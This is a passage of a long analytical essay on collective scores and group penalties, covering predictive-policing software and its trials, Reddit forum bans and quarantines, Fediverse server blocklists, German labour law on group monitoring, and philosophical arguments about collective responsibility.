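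Whether people would pad a team's figure as readily as their own depends on how the operator calculates it. If the score is the average number of queries, one member of a team of ten who sends 100 useless queries raises the average by only ten and shares the credit with her colleagues, so she has less reason to do it than she would on a list of individuals. Padding is much easier if the score is the share of active users, because one idle member of the same team can add ten percentage points by sending a single prompt in four weeks. A manager whose team is below expectation on Benchmarks could gain 30 points by asking three idle members to do this, without changing anyone's work. These examples are only arithmetic, since Microsoft's announcements describe what managers can see and don't report how teams responded.

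Few studies separate the effect of a team score made by software from the effects of pay and individual monitoring. The bakery trial isolated the effect of a team bonus, but its score was each shop's ordinary sales total, so it did not test a software score. Drivers for Amazon's contractors were subject to spoken alerts, video, personal ratings, company scorecards and bonuses all at once, so it is impossible to tell from Amazon's before-and-after figures which of these led drivers to slow down.

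### When German law treats a group as its members

German labour courts have had to decide whether monitoring a group amounts to monitoring the people in it. The question arises under section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act, which requires an employer to get the agreement of the works council, the elected body that represents employees, before using technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the employer and the council cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. The Federal Labour Court counts any device that can monitor employees as "designed to" do so, whatever the employer intends.

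On 18 February 1986, the court held that the works council's right applies to equipment that records a group's output if the pressure on the group passes through to its individual members. This happened where workers in a small, easily observed group earned a joint piece rate, which is pay based on what the group produces. One person's slow work cost the others money, and they could see who was responsible. The court confirmed the principle on 26 July 1994 and did not limit it to piece rates. Members of a group that is jointly responsible for its result can face the same pressure if they can tell who has fallen behind.

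Microsoft's minimum group size is meant to stop readers from working out what one person did, whereas the German court's test is whether the score puts pressure on that person. A score can do that even if the employer never learns who she is. A team of eight with a shared bonus could meet the German test despite exceeding Microsoft's minimum of five, while a loosely connected department of 40 with nothing at stake probably would not.

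The doctrine matters most where a device records only a joint result. A camera that logs each driver's events monitors individuals directly, so a works council can claim a say over it without an argument about groups. The same is probably true of software that keeps individual usage records but displays only averages. When Microsoft dropped its licence requirement for managers in 2026, its *Manager role license requirement update for team views* (2026) advised customers to involve any works council or employee representatives they had.

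## What happens when a neighbourhood is scored for crime?

People who live on a street that police software marks as high-risk seldom know about the mark, even though police may patrol the street because of it. Amazon's delivery drivers, by contrast, know that a scorecard affects their pay. The street markings come from place-based prediction, which forecasts where crime will occur rather than who will commit it. The best-documented system is PredPol, renamed Geolitica in 2021.

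### From crime reports to patrols

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes software that divides a map into squares of 150 by 150 metres, about the size of a city block. Early each morning, the software re-estimates a statistical model from the type, place and time of crimes in the past year's police records, then calculates an expected crime rate for every square. The 20 highest-ranked squares in each police division appear as boxes on a map, and officers visit them when they are not answering calls.

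The model comes from the study of earthquakes, where one shock makes others nearby more likely. It gives each square the rate

λ = μ + Σ θωe^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's steady background rate, and each past crime, at time tᵢ, raises the rate by an amount that fades. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω is the speed at which the effect fades. Suppose θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 a day. One square has a background rate of 0.03 crimes a day, about eleven a year, and another has 0.02. The day after a burglary in the second square, its rate is 0.02 + 0.018 = 0.038, which is higher than the first square's. A week after the burglary, it has dropped to just under the first square's 0.03.

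The software issues a new forecast every day, but its ranking changed slowly. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, 97 per cent of its boxes came up again the next day and 62 per cent 30 days later, compared with 3 per cent of a human analyst's boxes after 30 days. A high score is therefore close to a standing rating of the block.

### Does it reduce crime?

Mohler and colleagues first tested accuracy. On 58 days in early 2013, the software and a police analyst in Kent each chose boxes on a map, and officers saw neither set. The software's boxes contained 9.8 per cent of the target crimes in Maidstone and 6.8 per cent in Sevenoaks, compared with 6.8 and 4.0 per cent for the analyst's. The boxes covered about 0.1 per cent of the land, so both did far better than chance, though more than 90 per cent of the crimes happened elsewhere.

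The Los Angeles trial also tested the effect on crime, in three police divisions over 510 days between 2011 and 2013. Each day, a random draw decided whether officers got the software's map or an analyst's, and the officers did not know which they had. Every 1,000 minutes of patrol in the software's boxes was associated with about one fewer crime (0.98). The figure for the analysts' boxes was 0.47, which could have been due to chance. At average patrol levels, the software's figure amounts to 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, a reduction of 7.4 per cent.

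Mohler and colleagues calculated that percentage against a baseline of no patrols in boxes, but CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that summarises research, presents it as a gain over the analysts' patrols. The software's advantage over the analysts was 0.51 crimes per 1,000 minutes, with a standard error of about 0.67, so it could easily be due to chance too. The raw counts were also close. In the Foothill division, police recorded 346 target crimes on 62 software days and 347 on 62 analyst days. In North Hollywood the averages were 8.7 and 8.9 a day.

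The estimate for patrol time also has a problem, because the draw decided which map officers carried but not how long they spent in the boxes. They patrolled the boxes in their spare time, and they had less of it on days when crime kept them busy. Some link between more patrol and less crime would therefore appear even if the patrols had no effect on crime.

Five of the seven authors disclose ties to PredPol in the paper. Mohler and Brantingham co-founded the company, and Short, Bertozzi and Tita sat on its board of advisers. The other two authors worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police.

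Researchers at RAND, a non-profit institute, had no such stake when they evaluated a 2012 trial in Shreveport, Louisiana. The police used their own statistical model to estimate each block's chance of a property crime in the coming month. Three randomly chosen districts sent officers on overtime to the blocks with the highest forecasts, while three similar districts sent theirs to recent clusters of crime. RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with forecasts.

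This is weak evidence that forecasts are useless, because six districts are too few to detect a modest effect. The districts also never held the monthly meetings where they were supposed to agree on tactics, and the hours they put in fell by more than 60 per cent. In the first four months, two of the forecast districts cut property crime by 35 per cent relative to their control districts, but the gain did not last. Those two shared a command and a style of patrol that the third forecast district did not use, so the drop may have been due more to what officers did than to the map.

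In 2023 The Markup checked PredPol's forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, whose police had bought the software but rarely used it. That made the city a good test, because patrols guided by the forecasts could hardly have prevented the predicted crimes. Of 5,722 predictions of robbery or aggravated assault in 2018, 0.6 per cent matched a reported crime, and of 10,141 burglary predictions, 0.1 per cent did. The Markup judged this only slightly better than choosing places at random.

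The hit rates sound worse than they are because the software made 80 predictions a day in a city that recorded about one crime a day of the predicted types. Even if every crime had matched one prediction, only 1.4 per cent of the predictions would have come true. The Los Angeles trial had a similar rate. In Southwest, on days when officers did not have the software's map, 46 crimes occurred inside its boxes in 117 days, or about one crime per hundred boxes at 40 boxes a day. A fairer measure is the share of crimes that occurred inside the boxes. In Plainfield it was 34 out of 336, or 10 per cent, roughly the same as in Maidstone. But Plainfield is a small city, so its boxes covered much more of the map, and The Markup enlarged them slightly in the software's favour.

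The main evidence on routine use is the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019). The inspector general could not tell whether PredPol reduced crime, partly because two systems for logging patrol time disagreed. One recorded 3,877 hours in a year for the Devonshire area and the other recorded 901. In January 2019 police cars made 24,247 visits to boxes, and about 74 per cent lasted less than a minute. The average stop in the trial had lasted 20 minutes. Some of that gap arises because GPS also counted cars that were only driving through, and the box with the most visits, 458, contained a police building. Even so, the gap leaves little reason to expect the trial's results from everyday use.

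### What is in use now

Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the company behind the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving its customers to a similar product. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought the prediction model's source code, so the studies above provide little evidence about the software that replaced it.

Kent Police cancelled its PredPol contract after finding it "challenging" to show that the software reduced crime, according to Wilding and Burgess's *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*, a 2026 investigation by the British newsroom Liberty Investigates and WIRED. The investigation mainly covers Avon and Somerset Police, which built at least 23 models. The ones it describes mostly score people, such as likely offenders or children at risk, rather than places.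 Staff at Bristol's council had stopped using two of the models by mid-2023 because they no longer trusted the results.

Britain is nevertheless expanding police use of AI. The government has created PoliceAI, a body with £75 million of backing, to bring AI tools to the 43 police forces of England and Wales. The College of Policing, which hosts it, is examining about 100 tools already in use, some of which make predictions. Statewatch's *New technology, old injustice* (2025) examined crime-prediction systems in several countries and found that most use historical data, such as police data. The EU's AI Act restricts some predictions about individuals but largely does not restrict crime maps. None of these sources gives the number of forces still using place-based systems, so it is hard to say whether their use is growing or declining.

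### How records can feed on themselves

The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) analysed more than 5.9 million PredPol predictions that reporters had found on an unsecured server. Neighbourhoods that received few predictions tended to be whiter and better off, and many went years without one. PredPol replied that its software uses no data on race (The Markup, 2021). The pattern alone does not prove bias, since some kinds of crime may be more common in poorer areas, but police records also depend on where police look for crime.

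Suppose two areas have equal crime, but police happen to have recorded 51 offences in area A and 49 in area B. Each day the software sends the patrol to the area with the higher count, and the patrol records one more offence there. After 100 days the counts are 151 and 49. Area A now appears to have about three times as much crime as area B, though the actual amounts are equal.

The result depends on which offences are counted. In the table, residents of each area may also report one offence a day, wherever the patrol goes.

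| What the software counts | Area A after 100 days | Area B after 100 days | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only offences that patrols record | 151 | 49 | 75.5% |
| Patrols' records and residents' reports | 251 | 149 | 62.8% |
| Only residents' reports | 151 | 149 | 50.3% |

Adding residents' reports to the data dilutes the error, but A's lead stops growing only when patrols' own discoveries are left out. Even then, A gets the patrol every day because the rule always sends it to the area with the higher count, though in real life chance would soon reverse a lead of two. Ensign and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved that such loops arise in a mathematical model and that residents' reports weaken them without removing them. Their remedy is to divide each discovery by the probability that the patrol visited that area. If the patrol visits A with a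 probability of 0.51 and B with 0.49, each discovery in A counts as 1/0.51 offences and each in B as 1/0.49, so both counts grow by one a day on average. This works only if police visit both areas at least sometimes.

Lum and Isaac, in *To predict and serve?* (2016), looked for the feedback loop in real records by running PredPol's published algorithm on drug crimes in Oakland, California, and noting which map squares it would have flagged on each day of 2011. It would have sent police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although a national health survey implied that the two groups used drugs at roughly equal rates. Lum and Isaac then added 20 per cent to the recorded crimes wherever the algorithm sent police, and it assigned a steadily higher probability to crime being concentrated there. The 20 per cent was an assumption, so the simulation shows what happens if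 patrols find extra crime but doesn't measure how much they find.

PredPol answered, in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it leaves out drug crime because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. This is a good answer for burglary and car theft, the crimes in the Los Angeles trial, because someone whose car is stolen will usually call the police whether or not a patrol passed that day. The trial's results in Southwest offer a small check. The software's boxes held 4.7 per cent of the target crimes there when officers did not have its map, and 3.9 per cent when they did. If patrols had turned up many extra crimes, the share should have risen. The fall is small enough to be chance, but it gives no sign of a feedback loop.

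In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that residents' reports are uneven too, because some neighbourhoods call the police more readily than others. She is right, but this is a different fault from the feedback loop. If two areas each suffer 100 burglaries, and residents report 60 in the first and 40 in the second, the software will predict more burglaries in the first area every year, but patrols will not widen the gap. The loop is a more serious worry for offences such as gun crime, which Plainfield's predictions included, because some of it comes to light only when officers search somebody.

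### Would residents behave differently?

A team score is supposed to work because members know the target, want the reward and can do something about it. Hardly any of this holds for a street. The bakery's staff knew their sales target, but police give the map to officers, not residents. Even people with a personal score often learn of it late. Lum and Isaac describe Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old in Chicago who found out that he was on a police list of likely participants in violence when a commander came to his home. Nobody visits a block to tell its residents about their score. Denmark is an exception, since it publishes lists of neighbourhoods and attaches consequences to them.

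Residents also lack the powers that make peer policing plausible. Grameen Bank borrowers choose their partners, and an employer can dismiss a reckless driver. But people live where they do because of rent, work or family, and they cannot expel a neighbour. The offender may also come from another district. If a thief drives in and steals a car, the theft raises the score of the square where the car was parked.

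A resident would also gain little from a lower score. Suppose a square has eleven crimes a year and she prevents two of them by persuading a neighbour's son to stop stealing cars. She benefits from having fewer thefts on her street, but she would want that even without the software. The score adds only a possible change in police patrols, and she may want more patrols. In Holmström's scheme every member prefers the bonus to no bonus, but residents of one street may disagree about whether a police visit is a penalty or a service.

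Residents can lower the score most easily by not reporting crime. One unreported theft in that square would cut its yearly count by 9 per cent without making anyone safer. A resident who disliked the patrols and knew about the software would have some reason not to report crime, much as the contractors' drivers had reason to cover their cameras. None of the trials tested what residents do when they know their street's score, so there is no evidence either way.

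The patrols may well change behaviour. Mohler and colleagues suggest that an offender who sees an officer lies low for a few hours. This is ordinary deterrence, and it would work equally well if the officer had picked the street at random. Shreveport came closest to enlisting neighbours. After a crime in a high-risk block, officers in two districts questioned witnesses and people living nearby, and RAND lists better community relations and intelligence among the programme's successes. But the officers were asking for help, and nobody threatened to penalise the block if it gave none.

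### What the map does to officers

Officers see the score, so any direct effect on conduct should appear in theirs. In Los Angeles, officers were told to go to the box and use their own judgement once there. Officers in the two Shreveport districts went further. They stopped people in high-risk blocks for breaking local ordinances or acting suspiciously, checked their records, and searched or arrested some of those with serious records or outstanding warrants. Someone doing the same thing a few streets away was less likely to meet an officer looking for a reason to talk to them.

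It is unclear whether such maps make policing less fair. The Los Angeles inspector general summarises a second study of the same trial, which found more arrests in the locations the software chose, apparently because they had more crime, and no significant change in the share of arrested people who were from minorities. The Markup compared predictions with arrests in 11 police forces and found that arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime that day. Both studies counted arrests, so a map could lead officers to stop and question more people without arresting them, and neither result would change.

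In the United States, an officer needs reasonable suspicion about a person to stop them, and a box on a map gives almost no information about any one person in it. Suppose a box has a 1 per cent chance of a crime during a shift and 200 people pass through. If a crime would have one offender, the chance that a given passer-by is the offender is 1 in 20,000. Treating the box as a fact about him would be a clear case of the ecological fallacy. The Los Angeles police accepted a similar point about their bulletins on "chronic offenders", which named individuals but warned officers not to use them to justify a stop without further specific facts. A box names nobody, so it should count for less than those bulletins.

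In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that being in a high-crime area is not enough to justify a stop, but that officers may weigh it alongside other facts. An officer might therefore cite the software's forecast as evidence of a high-crime area, even if earlier patrols helped to produce the high count of recorded crime. Lum and Isaac warn that this moves accountability from the police chief, who once had to justify where patrols went, to software that looks scientific. The chief should answer for sending officers to a street, and each officer should answer for stopping a particular person there, with reasons that would hold without the forecast.

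Predictions about individuals make the duty to explain harder to meet. A September 2026 post on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relays a 404 Media report that US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who then pull over drivers not suspected of a specific crime. For maps of places, there is little evidence of how often a forecast contributes to a stop. In 2019 the Los Angeles inspector general recommended that the police department collect precise data on what officers do in the forecast boxes.

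## What happens when a platform penalises a whole community?

Members of an online forum usually find out when the site's owners penalise it, and they can leave far more easily than residents can leave a heavily patrolled street. Forums also have moderators, who can delete posts and expel people. Levinson's argument for collective sanctions fits online communities better than most groups, because somebody in them has the knowledge and the power to stop offenders.

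### What members lose, and who decides

Reddit puts a warning in front of a quarantined forum and removes it from search results, recommendations and the page of the site's most popular posts. In "restricted mode", most members can no longer post. A ban closes the forum and removes its old posts, but members keep their accounts.

Some networks have no owner who could do any of this. The Fediverse consists of thousands of independently run servers, many of them running Mastodon software, and people on different servers can follow and answer one another. Roth and Lai (2024), in *Securing Federated Platforms*, explain that if someone on another server posts abuse, an administrator can remove only the copies that her own users see. To go further, she can "defederate", which cuts all contact between the two servers.

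| Measure | What an ordinary member loses | Who or what triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Visibility and new members | Reddit staff |
| Restricted mode | Usually the ability to post | Reddit staff |
| Ban | The forum and its archive | Reddit staff |
| Server disconnection | Contacts on the other server | The other server's administrator |
| Shared blocklist | Contacts on every server that adopts the list | Volunteers compile the list, and software may apply it automatically |
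| Removal of linked accounts | The account | Usually software and staff together |

AI plays a smaller part in most of these penalties than it does in policing or delivery vans. In the studies of Reddit, researchers mainly used it for measurement, with classifiers scoring each comment from 0 to 1 for "toxicity", roughly how likely readers are to find it rude or abusive.

### Reddit's bans and quarantines

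In the summer of 2015 Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate, which had more than 150,000 subscribers and existed to ridicule overweight people, and r/CoonTown, a racist forum with more than 20,000. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) identified words that were unusually common in the two forums and selected by hand those used mostly as hate speech. They tracked these words in the posts of former members and of similar users who had not belonged. More members than expected left Reddit, and those who stayed used at least 80 per cent less hate speech. Hate speech did not change significantly in the forums they moved to.

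Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, object that the analysis includes posts inside the banned forums. If a member used 90 such words in the forum and 10 elsewhere, closing the forum would look like a 90 per cent fall even if he carried on exactly as before everywhere else. The objection does not affect the finding that other forums got no worse, which answers the worry that a ban merely spreads the problem around the site. According to *The Aftermath of Disbanding an Online Hateful Community* (2018), members of r/fatpeoplehate tried to rebuild by creating new forums, but Reddit's staff and other forums' moderators stopped this within a day or two.

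A quarantined forum stays open, so researchers can see what its members do next. In *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit*, Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) studied r/TheRedPill, an anti-feminist forum that Reddit quarantined in September 2018, and r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump that it quarantined in June 2019. For each forum, they compared activity in the six months before and after the quarantine with trends in 100 other forums. The number of new users fell by 79.5 per cent in r/TheRedPill and by 58 per cent in r/The_Donald. Existing members of r/TheRedPill posted about half as much as before, while those of r/The_Donald posted about as much as before. Misogynistic language in r/TheRedPill and racist language in r/The_Donald hardly changed.

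#### The mass ban of 2020

On 29 June 2020 Reddit prohibited hateful content and closed about 2,000 forums. Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, followed 16,828 regular members of 15 of the most popular closed forums. They examined only what these members wrote elsewhere on Reddit in the seven months before and after the ban, and compared the change with that of about 17,000 users of three large general forums.

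| | Members of banned forums | Users of general forums |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped commenting on Reddit | 15.6% | About 2% |
| Average toxicity before, among those who stayed | 0.147 | 0.120 |
| Average toxicity after, among those who stayed | 0.141 | 0.119 |

Those who left had been more toxic than those who stayed, with an average toxicity score of 0.167. Cima and colleagues estimated that toxicity fell by 4.1 per cent among those who stayed. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis without a comparison group, had estimated a fall of 6.6 per cent.

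Although the averages do not show it, some people got worse. About 5 per cent of those who stayed, some 700 people, raised their toxicity score by more than 0.1. Cima and colleagues call this an increase of over 70 per cent, but they measure it against the group's average, not each person's earlier score. They attribute the rise to resentment, but some of it is probably chance, because the average score of someone who writes few comments varies a lot between periods. Still, the pattern held among users with steady activity, and the spread of scores widened more among members of the banned forums than in the comparison group. Most of the 700 did not become much more active or attract more replies, so their effect on others was probably small.

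The figures also show that membership of a banned forum reveals little about a person's conduct elsewhere. If toxicity scores followed bell curves with the averages and spreads that Cima and colleagues report, there would be only about a 60 per cent chance that a random member who stayed had been more toxic before the ban than a random user of the general forums.

Di Lizia and Shevchenko used nearly all of Reddit's public comments from 2020 and counted slurs instead of toxicity. After the ban, members of the closed forums used about 20 per cent fewer slurs elsewhere on the site. The drop remained when the researchers compared members with other people in the same discussions, so it was not just the result of members moving to politer forums.

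Di Lizia and Shevchenko also found that the ban did not drive members away, and that the most involved members wrote 10 per cent more comments elsewhere. Total commenting could rise even if 15.6 per cent of members left. If 100 members write ten comments a week each, and 15 leave while the other 85 start writing 13, the total rises from 1,000 to 1,105. The change in commenting also differed between forums. In Cima and colleagues' data, users of the general forums wrote 72 per cent as many comments after the ban as before. Members of r/ChapoTrapHouse, a large left-wing forum, wrote 80 per cent as many outside their old forum, and members of r/The_Donald only 56 per cent. That fits Di Lizia and Shevchenko's finding that left-wing members account for the increase.

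The reason the slurs declined is less clear. Reddit introduced its new rule for all users on the day it closed the forums, and the rule was more restrictive for people who used slurs than for people who didn't. The fall was also about as large among occasional visitors to the banned forums as among devoted ones. If losing the forums were the main cause, devoted members should have changed more. A clearer message about what Reddit would tolerate seems a better explanation, and it would match Xiao and colleagues' finding that stating a norm reduced lying more than a collective penalty did.

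### Where the members went

A platform can improve its own figures by sending its worst users elsewhere. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) follows two communities that moved from Reddit to their own websites. Members of r/Incels, a forum for men who blame women and their own looks for their lack of a partner, moved when Reddit banned it in November 2017. Members of r/The_Donald moved when Reddit put it into restricted mode in February 2020, four months before banning it. The researchers compared posts from the 120 days before and after each move.

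Both communities shrank. Average daily posts fell by 55 per cent among Trump's supporters and by 73 per cent among the incels, and fewer newcomers joined. The people who moved had been unusually active on Reddit, which made users seem more active after the move. But matching identical usernames across the old and new sites showed that most people posted less after moving. The most active quarter posted roughly a quarter as much as before.

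Among posts by Trump's supporters that mentioned favourite targets such as "leftists", the share that the classifier rated as highly toxic rose by 42 per cent after the move, then began to decline. The incels showed no significant change. If the number of posts about these targets fell by 55 per cent like the rest, the number of toxic ones would still have dropped by about a third, since 0.45 × 1.42 is 0.64. So the move probably reduced the total amount of abuse but left the remaining members in a more hostile group.

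Only about a fifth of the users on the Trump supporters' new site had a matching Reddit name. Both communities had leaders who organised a move to a public website, and members who scatter into private channels are much harder to study. Counting posts also can't measure what a small, hostile group might do, which remains a worry.

### When one server cuts off another

Server administrators in the Fediverse can penalise a whole community by disconnecting from its server, without any higher authority. In *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity*, Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw (2024) studied what happened to people on both sides of these disconnections in 2021 and 2022. They collected about 104 million public posts and checked servers' published block records daily for new entries.

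The study included only people who had something to lose because they had replied to someone on the other server in the 91 days before the disconnection. It excluded accounts that posted rarely and those that went through disconnections on more than one day.

The researchers then looked for an unaffected account to compare with each affected one. They sorted accounts into bands by total posts, recent posts, replies sent, number of other servers replied to, and number of active accounts on the home server, then chose the closest match within the same bands. They discarded 139 of the 397 accounts on blocked servers and 63 of the 213 on blocking servers because nothing matched them well enough. That left 258 accounts on 71 blocked servers and 150 on 52 blocking servers.

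| Median change in posts, 91 days after against 91 days before | Affected accounts | Matched accounts |
|---|---|---|
| On blocked servers | −135.5 (21.9%) | −18 (9.5%) |
| On blocking servers | −54.5 (10.7%) | −53.5 (11.1%) |

A regression that allows for existing trends gives a similar answer. It estimates that being blocked cut a person's posting by about 21 per cent, with a plausible range of 11 to 31 per cent. For people on the blocking servers, it estimates a fall of 8 per cent, with a range from a 22 per cent fall to a 7 per cent rise. Colglazier and colleagues conclude that administrators can block a server without making their own users less active. The comparison of medians supports this, but the regression used fewer accounts, so it cannot rule out a sizeable fall in posting on the blocking servers too.

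Toxicity did not detectably change on either side of the block, so there was no sign that blocked users retaliated with more abuse or reformed. Colglazier and colleagues had expected little effect because blocked users may never learn why they were blocked, and people cannot correct conduct if nobody has told them it is a problem.

The administrators did not block servers at random, and the study covers only public posts and blocks that servers disclose. It also measures a mild version of the penalty, since losing contact with one server out of thousands is much less severe than appearing on a list that hundreds of administrators copy.

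### A reputation that every member shares

A troll whose server is blocked can easily set up another, so administrators share lists of servers to block. *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,807 Mastodon servers with at least ten active users. Only 364 published a list of the servers they blocked, and only 169 of those 364 gave reasons, most often spam, harassment and bots. Someone on a blocked server may therefore be unable to find out who has blocked it or why.

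Some blocklist compilers turn other administrators' decisions into a group score. The Bad Space list gives each server a "heat rating", the percentage of the list's source communities that block that server. In *Fediverse Blocklists*, Gehl counted ten source communities. An administrator chooses a maximum rating and blocks every server above it. Another list, Seirdy Tier-0, includes a server if at least 15 of 27 source lists block it. Administrators can use software such as FediCheck to apply a list and keep it up to date automatically.

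Fifteen votes are strong evidence only if the voters judged separately. Suppose one administrator blocks a server by mistake and 14 others on the panel copy her list without checking. The server now has 15 blocks and qualifies for the shared list, which other administrators then import. Compilers review entries by hand to prevent this, but Gehl reports that critics fear such copying because it would leave a wrongly listed server with little chance of reconnecting.

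Even an accurate block affects people who did nothing wrong. One of the 12 people whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed described borderline cases in which a user deserves suspension but has not clearly broken his own server's rules, so blocking the whole server seems excessive. Another thought a mistaken block caused at most "some temporary loss of communication" and was far less risky than letting harassment through. That view is sensible for someone protecting her own users, but the mistake harms people on the other server.

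Sometimes a community is penalised for something other than its members' conduct. In 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced that its Threads network would connect to the Fediverse. Hwang, Rollins and colleagues (2025), in *Governing Together*, recount that administrators circulated a pledge to block any server that Meta owned, so they had decided against Threads users before any of them could misbehave. The administrators objected to the company, but its users would lose contact with people on the servers that blocked it.

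#### How to get off a list

Oliphant, who compiles one of the older lists, told Gehl that a blocked administrator should make amends with the servers that blocked hers. If eight of ten sources block a server and one unblocks it, the count drops to seven and the server may move to a less severe tier. The Bad Space has a form for appeals, and its members interview the administrator and vote. IFTAS, a non-profit that publishes a list called CARIAD, has a formal appeals procedure and has been working on tools that withdraw blocks automatically. Those tools would help only where administrators subscribe to updates. If they downloaded the list as a file, a mistaken block stays in force until somebody removes it by hand.

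An ordinary member mostly depends on her administrator to do this. Otherwise she can move to another server and, in theory, take her contacts with her. But Colglazier and colleagues note that when one Mastodon server blocks another, the software deletes the follower links between them, so she may have to find those people again.

### Accounts judged to act together

Platforms also remove sets of accounts that appear to belong to one operation. Roth and Lai explain why the posts often don't reveal that the accounts are connected. Around the 2016 American election, for example, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a Twitter account under the name "Crystal Johnson", supposedly an African-American woman, and most of what the account posted was true. Platforms therefore look at behaviour, such as fake accounts, bulk posting and manipulated like counts.

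If one operator runs every account in the cluster, removing them all punishes no one else. The penalty becomes collective only when the platform links someone else to the cluster, perhaps because she reposts the same slogans at the same hours as the fake accounts. Levinson's argument cannot justify punishing her, because she does not know the other "members" and has no power over them.

Such mistakes can be common even when the software is rarely wrong. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, of which 1,000 are fake. Its software catches 900 of the fakes and wrongly links one in every thousand honest accounts to them. It flags 999 honest accounts and 900 fakes, so more than half of those flagged are honest. Human reviewers can reduce that share, but they will struggle if the only evidence is the timing of the accounts' activity.

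Researchers use similar rules to clean their data. Cima and colleagues treated an account as a bot if it had posted two or more comments at the same moment, which removed 741 of 17,569 accounts, and they checked a sample of comments by hand. Losing a few real people does little harm to a study of thousands, but if a platform used the same rule to ban people, everyone it wrongly flagged would lose their account. There is much less evidence on cluster removals than on forum bans. Cima and colleagues cite three studies of Twitter's mass removals, including one of their own, and note that none assessed the effects.

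### Holding moderators to account

Reddit's moderators are volunteers who write their forum's rules, delete posts and ban users. Reddit expects them to enforce the site-wide rules too, which before 2020 mainly meant stopping illegal activity, calls for violence and the publication of private information. Since June 2020 they have also had to keep out hateful content. If they fail, the company can act against the forum, as it did with r/The_Donald. It first quarantined the forum over violent comments. Eight months later it removed several moderators and stopped most members from posting, and it finally banned the forum.

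Removing the moderators is easier to defend than closing the forum, which also penalises ordinary members who could not delete other people's posts. The moderators had a duty and the power to carry it out, which is most of what Porter and colleagues require for someone to deserve blame.

Fediverse administrators judge one another in much the same way. One told Zhang and colleagues that she blocks a server when its moderators do not respond to a complaint or are themselves the problem. Another reads a server's rules to see whether they permit hate speech. These tests are meant to judge the people in charge, but they can give the wrong result. A participant in Hwang and colleagues' workshops said that his server takes longer to decide cases because it does so democratically, and that others might block it for being slow. Hwang and colleagues point out that the Fediverse's shared protocol gives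 servers a way to disconnect but no way to settle a dispute.

There is little sign that the threat of a group penalty makes moderators enforce more. Reddit intended quarantines partly as a warning that would lead communities to watch themselves and avoid a ban. If moderators had responded by removing more hateful posts, the language in r/TheRedPill and r/The_Donald should have improved, but it did not. After the quarantine, the moderators of r/The_Donald instead built a backup website and advertised it in pinned posts. A leading member of r/Incels had also discussed a move to another site with its moderators before the ban. That ban came only two weeks after the quarantine, which left them little time to reform. Heckathorn's theory of peer pressure allows for this kind of resistance.

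Moderators of such forums often share the views the platform objects to, and they can rebuild the forum elsewhere. Levinson's condition that members have knowledge and power is therefore not enough, because the people with power must also prefer keeping the forum to keeping its offenders. A warning might work much better on moderators who agree with the rules but have enforced them loosely, perhaps because they are overworked. The two quarantined forums were among the most defiant on Reddit, so they are a poor guide to how these more cooperative moderators would respond. A platform could test this by comparing how many posts moderators remove before and after a warning, in forums of both kinds.

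## Is it fair or lawful to hold people to their group's score?

When Reddit closes a forum over hateful posts, members who never wrote one lose it too. Whether that is fair depends partly on what a penalty is for, and moral philosophers disagree about that. A smaller case shows where they differ. Five warehouse workers will each get a £200 bonus if their team has no safety breach that month. A camera records one of them, Tom, driving a forklift without his seat belt, and all five lose the bonus. The firm keeps £1,000, of which £800 would have gone to workers who broke no rule.

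### Three views of the lost bonus

The philosopher H. D. Lewis, in his 1948 article *Collective Responsibility*, was especially certain that nobody can be morally responsible for another person's conduct. If only personal fault justifies a penalty, Tom may lose his £200 and the other four should keep theirs. If Priya, one of the four, saw Tom without his belt and said nothing, she arguably let the team down too, though much less than he did, but that doesn't justify docking the three who were working on another floor.

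The firm might answer that it has penalised only Tom, because the others never earned the bonus. That is a good answer when a bonus pays for a joint result. If a bakery shop misses its sales target, there are no extra sales to share, and an assistant who worked hard there has not been punished. The answer is much weaker in the warehouse, where the four did a month's safe work and the firm benefited from it. If calling the money a bonus settled the matter, a firm could cut everybody's basic pay by £200, offer the money back as a bonus, and then withhold it without penalising anyone.

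In a 1968 article with the same title as Lewis's, the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg separated liability from guilt, which Lewis's principle does not distinguish. Liability can pass from one person to another, as when a guarantor repays a friend's loan, but guilt cannot. So a firm might be entitled to keep the four workers' money, but never to reprimand them or put a warning on their files.

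Feinberg did not think that this made collective liability easy to justify. He discussed frankpledge, a medieval English system in which small groups of men had to answer for one another's conduct. He thought a criminal law of that kind would be reasonable only if the members already had close ties, professional policing was impractical, the arrangement was a familiar part of their lives, and those who answered for others had reasonable control over them. The warehouse scheme fails the policing condition, because the camera identified Tom at once. A lost bonus is milder than a criminal penalty and perhaps needs less to justify it, but the reason for the condition still holds, because the firm does not need to make Tom's colleagues answer for him when it can deal with him directly.

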